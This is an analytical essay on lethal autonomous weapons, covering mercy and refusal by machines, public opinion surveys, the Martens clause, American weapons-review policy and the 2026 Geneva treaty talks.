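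My Lai also supports the other side, because having humans do the killing guaranteed neither mercy nor justice. Most of the soldiers who received the order to kill obeyed it, and a court convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest. *Warfare* also suggests that machines may be more transparent than soldiers, many of whom wouldn't report a comrade for such a killing. A robot with a recorder would keep a record of it, though its owners could erase it.

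Mercy can also mean sparing someone a soldier could lawfully kill. Scharre's sniper team could perhaps have lawfully shot the girl with the goats, but nobody suggested it. Heyns worried that engineers would design robots to meet only the legal minimum, which people sometimes exceed. An army could program its robots to spare children even where the law allows an attack, but it could not program them to show mercy in cases that nobody foresaw.

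Soldiers' ability to refuse orders matters most when a government turns its weapons on its own people. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The leadership imprisoned him and sent the troops in under other officers, who carried out the massacre. During the coup in Moscow two years later, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work, but a ruler who depends on soldiers has to worry that they will disobey. Heyns's report cites the observation that robots don't question their commanders or stage coups.

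Engineers could build robots that refuse unlawful orders. Arkin's ethical governor is one such design, and a machine that doesn't fear punishment might refuse more reliably than a conscript. But the owner decides what the machine refuses. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd would have to persuade or frighten thousands of soldiers, while with robots he would need only a few engineers to change the software. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that even a democracy may consider a machine's readiness to refuse a defect. For robots that police might use against crowds, the owner's control is a stronger objection than anything about the shepherd, because it concerns deliberate killing and becomes more serious as the robots get more reliable.

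### What the public thinks

Opponents of autonomous weapons commissioned three international surveys about them from the polling company Ipsos. In 2017, 56 percent of respondents in 23 countries opposed using the weapons in war. In 2018, 61 percent in 26 countries were opposed and 22 percent were in favour. In 2020, 61 percent in 28 countries were opposed and 21 percent were in favour. Interviewers described weapons that could select and attack targets "without human intervention" and contrasted them with drones that people control.

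The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, which Ipsos carried out online in January 2026, found more permissive attitudes. In each country, 1,000 people rated six military uses of AI from "not at all appropriate" (1) to "completely appropriate" (7). The most extreme was an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". It was the least popular use, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents gave higher ratings to AI that identified targets for air strikes or suggested attacks during combat.

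These results don't show that people have grown more tolerant since 2020. The earlier surveys asked about weapons that choose their own targets in war, whereas this one described a defensive system. It also told people that the targets were enemy units, which ruled out cases like the shepherd's. The surveys covered different countries, too. An average slightly above 4 can hide strong opposition. If half of the respondents chose 7 and half chose 2, the average would be 4.5.

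The survey also measured opposition on principle, for instance by asking how far people agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Those who agreed more strongly gave the autonomous weapon lower ratings. But a generally favourable view of AI, such as the belief that it will help the economy or manage crises, was more than four times as strongly associated with ratings of the weapon. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of the weapon, perhaps because they feared falling behind a rival. The survey can't show what caused these attitudes, because people answered it only once.

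In an experiment published in 2016, Horowitz gave Americans different information about autonomous weapons. They were considerably more supportive if they heard that other countries were developing the weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops. Some opposition therefore depends on what people are told, and survey questions that mention only the weapons will tend to find more opposition than questions that also mention saving soldiers' lives.

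### The Martens Clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons cite such surveys partly because of the Martens clause, a provision in the law of war. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments couldn't agree how to treat civilians who fought an occupying army. In its modern form, the clause says that in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by the principles of international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Heyns called the clause a binding rule and argued from its reference to humanity that people must make the decision to kill.

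Lawyers read the Martens clause in three main ways. On the narrowest reading, it only means that customary law may still forbid what no treaty does. On a broader reading, judges use humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules, such as how much care an attacker owes to civilians. On the broadest, a weapon that offends public conscience is illegal for that reason alone. Banning autonomous weapons without a new treaty would require the broadest reading, which has the least support in practice. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but couldn't conclude that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance.

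Even on that reading, the surveys are weak evidence. "Dictates" suggests a firm, considered moral conviction, but answers about autonomous weapons change with the wording and with what people hear about rivals. Majorities can also approve of terrible things. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans told Gallup they approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. If polls could make a weapon illegal, they could presumably also make one legal. The samples also leave out many of the people most affected. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine, Russia, Israel or South Korea.

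Public conscience has had more influence as a reason for governments to make new law. The preamble of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines cites the worldwide call for a ban as evidence of public conscience. Surveys would be better evidence if respondents first heard the best arguments on both sides and judged specific uses, such as a ship's gun firing at missiles, a robot guarding a depot and a drone searching a town for fighters. Surveys should also include people who live where armies would use the weapons, because a shepherd near the depot has more at stake than an online respondent in a country at peace.

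## What do law and government policy permit?

No treaty specifically bans or regulates autonomous weapons. An army may use one in war if the people who use it can still obey the ordinary rules on attacks, which is possible in some places and not in others. American policy allows the Pentagon to build any kind of autonomous weapon, even one that finds and attacks people unsupervised, if the weapon is lawful and senior officials approve it. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva tried to open negotiations on a treaty but agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which might not be legally binding.

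### Who has to obey the law

The law of war binds states and individuals, not machines, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. A robot therefore can't break it. The rule on precautions in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

If the perimeter gun fires alone, those people include the officer who switched it on. No rule requires him to approve each shot, but he must do what is feasible beforehand to ensure that the gun will fire only at lawful targets. He might manage this on a closed strip of ground between two armies. In the earlier village example, about half of the people the software flagged were civilians. An officer who switched on automatic fire knowing this would almost certainly be launching an indiscriminate attack, which the treaty forbids.

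The Pentagon's policies and most of the Geneva talks don't cover police outside armed conflict.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". In such a weapons review, government lawyers mainly ask three questions.

1. Has the state joined a treaty that bans this type of weapon, such as the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people?
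2. Does the weapon by its nature cause soldiers unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects?

The perimeter gun fires ordinary bullets, so the first two questions are easy. The third is harder than it would be for a rifle, because lawyers reviewing a rifle can assume that a soldier will decide whom to shoot. For a gun that fires on its own, they have to ask the testers how often its software is wrong in the places where the army plans to use it. They might approve the gun for a demilitarised zone but forbid it beside a village. A major software update may need a new review, but Article 36 doesn't specify how large a change has to be to require one.

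More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority have publicly described a regular procedure for reviewing new weapons. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States and Israel never joined, so Article 36 of the protocol doesn't bind them as a treaty rule. American lawyers have reviewed new weapons since the 1970s under the Pentagon's own policy. This lets the Pentagon set its own timetable, and it has told lawyers to finish most counter-drone reviews within ten days.

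### Which American weapons need senior approval

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. All weapons go through testing and legal review. The directive also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons unless they meet specific exemptions, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

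The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review and approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the head of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement and that the weapon has passed realistic tests.

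The exemptions depend mainly on what the weapon shoots at and whether an operator can stop it.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter gun that can fire only after approval | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Gun that fires at shells attacking a staffed base unless a guard stops it | No | Supervised local defence against objects |
| The same gun, firing at people unless a guard stops it | Yes | Its targets are people |
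| Gun that fires alone | Yes | Nobody supervises it |
| Weapon like the Harpy, which searches for radars | Yes | It attacks rather than defending a base, ship or vehicle |
| Jammer that chooses which drones to jam | No | It uses no physical force and harms nobody |

These lines are sensible, since they require review for weapons that choose people but not for the defences with the best case for automatic fire. But weapons that need review can still be approved. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. He called the revision "not a major policy change". It added a senior working group to advise on reviews and incorporated the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require, for example, that AI systems be traceable.

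The deputy defence secretary may waive either or both of the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. The waiver doesn't extend to the legal review. Without a public list of approvals and refusals, nobody outside the government can tell how often the Pentagon rejects a proposal. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any system.

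The directive is also only department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and people harmed by a weapon can't sue on the grounds that officials skipped a review.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. Officers approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed its contents in June. The new version says completely autonomous systems may become necessary.

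According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, the doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone would create serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use, and an appendix warns that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". The new version also puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm.

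The Joint Staff said the update came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and forecasts. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This doesn't contradict the doctrine, which predicts what forces may need later. But the Phalanx does select and strike targets in automatic mode, so the official must not have been counting older automated weapons as AI.

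Doctrine guides how officers plan and fight, but it doesn't approve weapons. The chapter on the future doesn't let a commander skip senior review for a gun that requires it. The chapter is more useful as evidence of what the military expects to ask for. The public can't examine the full text because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

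The White House ordered an update to the directive that keeps to four goals: faster adoption of AI, use of commercial technology, assurance that AI works as it should, and accountability. The memorandum doesn't specify which parts should change, but some of its definitions are demanding. "Robustness" includes performing well outside the conditions a system was designed for, which target recognition software still does badly. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which would be difficult with a drone that searches for targets after losing its radio link.

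The memorandum's goal of accountability is narrow, making commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, mainly those of Americans. The memorandum neither repeats nor cancels the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also orders officials to draw up standard methods for testing AI within 120 days and to plan a test range, both of which could better inform approval decisions.

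The 90 days ended on 3 September. The government still hadn't published a new version in late September, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which cited The Washington Post (Tan Jingjing (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). There appears to be no public record of a new version as of early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. It is not known what the update will change. Officials could have approved a new text without publishing it, as they did with the targeting doctrine, but they published both earlier versions of the directive.

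The most consequential proposal for the update comes from CSIS, which argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain" (the linked sensors, software and weapons that carry out an attack) as a weapon system. Software that finds and ranks people as targets for a commander could then need the same review as the weapon used to attack them. This would close a gap in the present rules, under which a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if a human approves a list of targets in seconds. It might also overload reviewers, because the military uses such software for many purposes besides choosing whom to kill.

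### Project Agincourt and a new command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build up and supply robots for all the armed services. Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to set it up. The *Straits Times* article "Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities" describes the command as part of a shift from expensive conventional weapons to cheap autonomous ones.

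The project's leaders set the timetable in a memo of 30 November. They want Congress consulted by the end of the year, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a working command by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

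Accounts differ on whether creating a new combatant command requires legislation. Vincent reports that it does, but National Law Review explains that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019. The second account is more specific and is supported by a precedent. Even so, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the command would probably need legislation to control its own budget and purchases. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget line and authority to run operational tests.

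These plans don't exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09, but they will put more pressure on its reviewers. National Law Review reports that the army's guidance for carrying out Hegseth's plan calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. Any of these that chooses human targets should need two senior reviews before then, and the officials who conduct them work for Hegseth, who wants the weapons quickly.

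### What other governments want

At the Geneva conference in November, governments disagreed mainly about whether to make new rules binding.

| State | Does Article 36 bind it? | Reported position on binding new rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Against |
| Russia | Yes | Against, and against the word "negotiate" |
| Israel | No | Against |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Against; preferred a non-binding agreement |
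| China | Yes | Supported them or was open to them |
| Ukraine | Yes | Supported them or was open to them |

Most of these positions come from a Guardian report that RBC-Ukraine summarised. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding deal. Infocom, a Greek news site, names Israel among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules. Press summaries leave out conditions that diplomats attach to their positions, so the table is a rough guide.

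China's position restricts it less than it might seem to. In 2022 it proposed banning autonomous weapons with features such as performing the whole task without human control, being impossible to stop, and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, one that people can switch off would be allowed. Britain has said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it doesn't want a treaty that would hold it to that.

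Ukraine is the most surprising supporter because it has tested weapons that choose their own targets. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, also lists it among the states that backed a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine may have calculated that limits on both armies would help the side with fewer soldiers, but a treaty would help only if Russia joined and obeyed it.

### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest. The bans would cover weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to target people. For all others, states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, keep the weapons away from civilians, and make sure people could supervise them and switch them off.

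| Weapon | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at missiles | Allowed, with limits |
| Harpy searching for radars over an empty area | Allowed, with limits |
| Harpy searching for radars over a town | Banned in that place |
| Perimeter gun that fires at people unless a guard stops it | Banned |
| Drone that keeps learning and may attack things its users never considered | Banned |
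| Drone that follows a truck a pilot has marked | Not covered, because a person chose the truck |

ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) gives the main reason for restricting autonomous weapons, which is that their users probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where. This is a good reason to ban unpredictable weapons and limit long searches, but a weaker reason to ban every weapon that targets people. A gun that covers one closed strip of ground for an hour may be more predictable than a weapon that searches a province for radars. The case for banning all weapons that target people depends more on the difficulty of recognising surrender and on the moral objections to letting a machine choose whom to kill.

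Awkwardly, the proposal would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank with three soldiers inside but not one soldier standing beside it. The ICRC can reply that a tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, whereas the soldier may be trying to surrender. The crew may also be trying to surrender, but an enemy tank is easier to recognise than an enemy soldier, and few tanks belong to civilians.

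### How the draft lost its safeguards

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, they couldn't agree to start negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2021). In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

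The UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, has put pressure on the convention's members. In 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. It adopted a second in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In November 2025, 156 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for a third resolution, which asked the convention's members to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty. The United States voted against it after supporting the 2024 resolution. The votes show widespread demand for rules, but they don't oblige any state to negotiate.

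By August 2026 the ICRC considered the experts' draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty. The group's chair told a later meeting that it had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The draft was weaker by that date. American and Russian diplomats, each with about ten lawyers, spent about 15 hours that last day editing it behind closed doors, according to the Washington Post report that Tan summarises.

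The final text dropped requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people check targets identified by AI before a strike. According to Human Rights Watch's account in Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, it also dropped references to designing and developing weapons, and referred only to the law of war instead of international law as a whole. That last change leaves out the human rights law that governs police. The text still recognises that obeying the law of war requires human judgement and control, and still restricts weapons that can't be used lawfully.

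Some of the deleted safeguards resemble parts of the Pentagon's own directive. The Americans may have wanted to avoid committing themselves while they rewrote the directive, or may have accepted such rules as policy but not as a step towards law. Both explanations are guesses, because the State Department didn't answer The Washington Post's questions, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI. Some objections to a word such as "predictable" are legitimate, since a treaty that didn't define it could forbid the Phalanx or permit almost anything.

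### A week in Geneva

The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda, and delegates had to cancel some formal sessions. Russia had used a similar tactic in 2023, when a dispute over the rules of procedure took up more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*.

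Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Around 100 states wanted binding rules, and early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, describes how the wording changed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
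|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
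| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version on the morning of 21 November. States have until 2028 to produce the instrument, according to an Associated Press article carried by WFTV. The word "elaborate" allows them to write a treaty, but they will have to agree separately on whether the instrument will be binding, and Russia or the United States can block that decision too.

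Decisions required consensus, so the majority couldn't outvote Russia, and no final vote took place. Long before the end, the majority was giving up one phrase after another to keep Russia in the agreement. Each concession was reasonable if the alternative was no process at all, but together they removed nearly everything the majority had asked for.

Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States equally, which is probably too simple. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians dragged out the talks and weren't acting in good faith, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. The Americans still opposed binding rules, and in September President Trump had told the UN that his country rejected any global scheme for controlling AI.

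Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters it was disappointing but could have been much worse. Two more years of talks may produce a common understanding of what human control requires, but the one reached during the previous three years held only until the last day.

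### Leaving the convention

States that want a treaty could instead negotiate it through the General Assembly or among themselves. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, set out the advantages and disadvantages before the Geneva conference. The Assembly has 193 members and can decide by a two-thirds majority, so no single state could veto a text. It could also deal with human rights, policing and the risk that autonomous weapons will escalate a crisis, all of which tend to get little attention under the convention.

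The main drawback of moving talks outside the convention is that the states with the most advanced weapons might stay away. SIPRI warns that a rule has limited effect without the large military powers, and that the convention is one of the few places where they still discuss arms control. Parallel talks could also produce incompatible rules and exhaust small delegations, and they wouldn't change what Russia or the United States wants.

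A weapons ban can change how armies behave even if the main powers don't join, but the countries facing the greatest threat may leave it, as the ban on anti-personnel mines shows. Canada and other states negotiated that ban outside the convention in 1997, after the convention's members failed to agree on one. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most of the world stopped making and trading these mines, and for decades even the United States hardly used them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the treaty.

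Negotiating a treaty outside the convention would be faster. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The convention's members haven't adopted new law restricting a weapon in about 30 years, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary. They did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it covers clearing unexploded munitions after the fighting.

### Is a new treaty a good idea?

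The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. They are right that it already forbids officers from using a gun in a village if the gun can't distinguish farmers from fighters. A treaty may add little to that rule, and a badly written one could outlaw ship defences or prevent armies from using a future weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Supporters reply that the general rules leave too much open. Two armies could test the same gun, find that it wrongly fires at one civilian in 1,000, and reach opposite conclusions in their secret weapons reviews, yet both could claim to follow the law. A treaty could require both to limit where and how long the gun fires, or forbid automatic fire at people. It could also set these rules before armies come to depend on such weapons. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. ABC News' *UN and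 Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that in August the UN and the ICRC warned that the race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway".

Verification is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missiles and search for chemical weapons, but the perimeter gun looks the same on every setting, and an engineer could change its software the day after an inspection. A state that obeyed the ban would have to trust an enemy that could break it with a software update. That is a serious objection for a country in Ukraine's position.

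Compliance with many other rules of war can't be verified in advance either. Nobody can check beforehand whether soldiers will shoot prisoners, but the ban on doing so gives soldiers grounds to refuse such an order and courts grounds to convict. A treaty could also require the recorders that Heyns suggested, though these would help more with investigating a wrongful attack than with proving before a war that an enemy was complying.

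The case for a treaty is therefore stronger for limits that an army can accept even if its enemy cheats. A ban on automatic fire at people in towns is one such limit, because an army fighting there has its own reasons to avoid killing civilians and can still use remote-controlled weapons. A ban on drones that search for enemy vehicles under heavy jamming would be much harder to accept, because if only one side obeyed it, that side could lose the battle.
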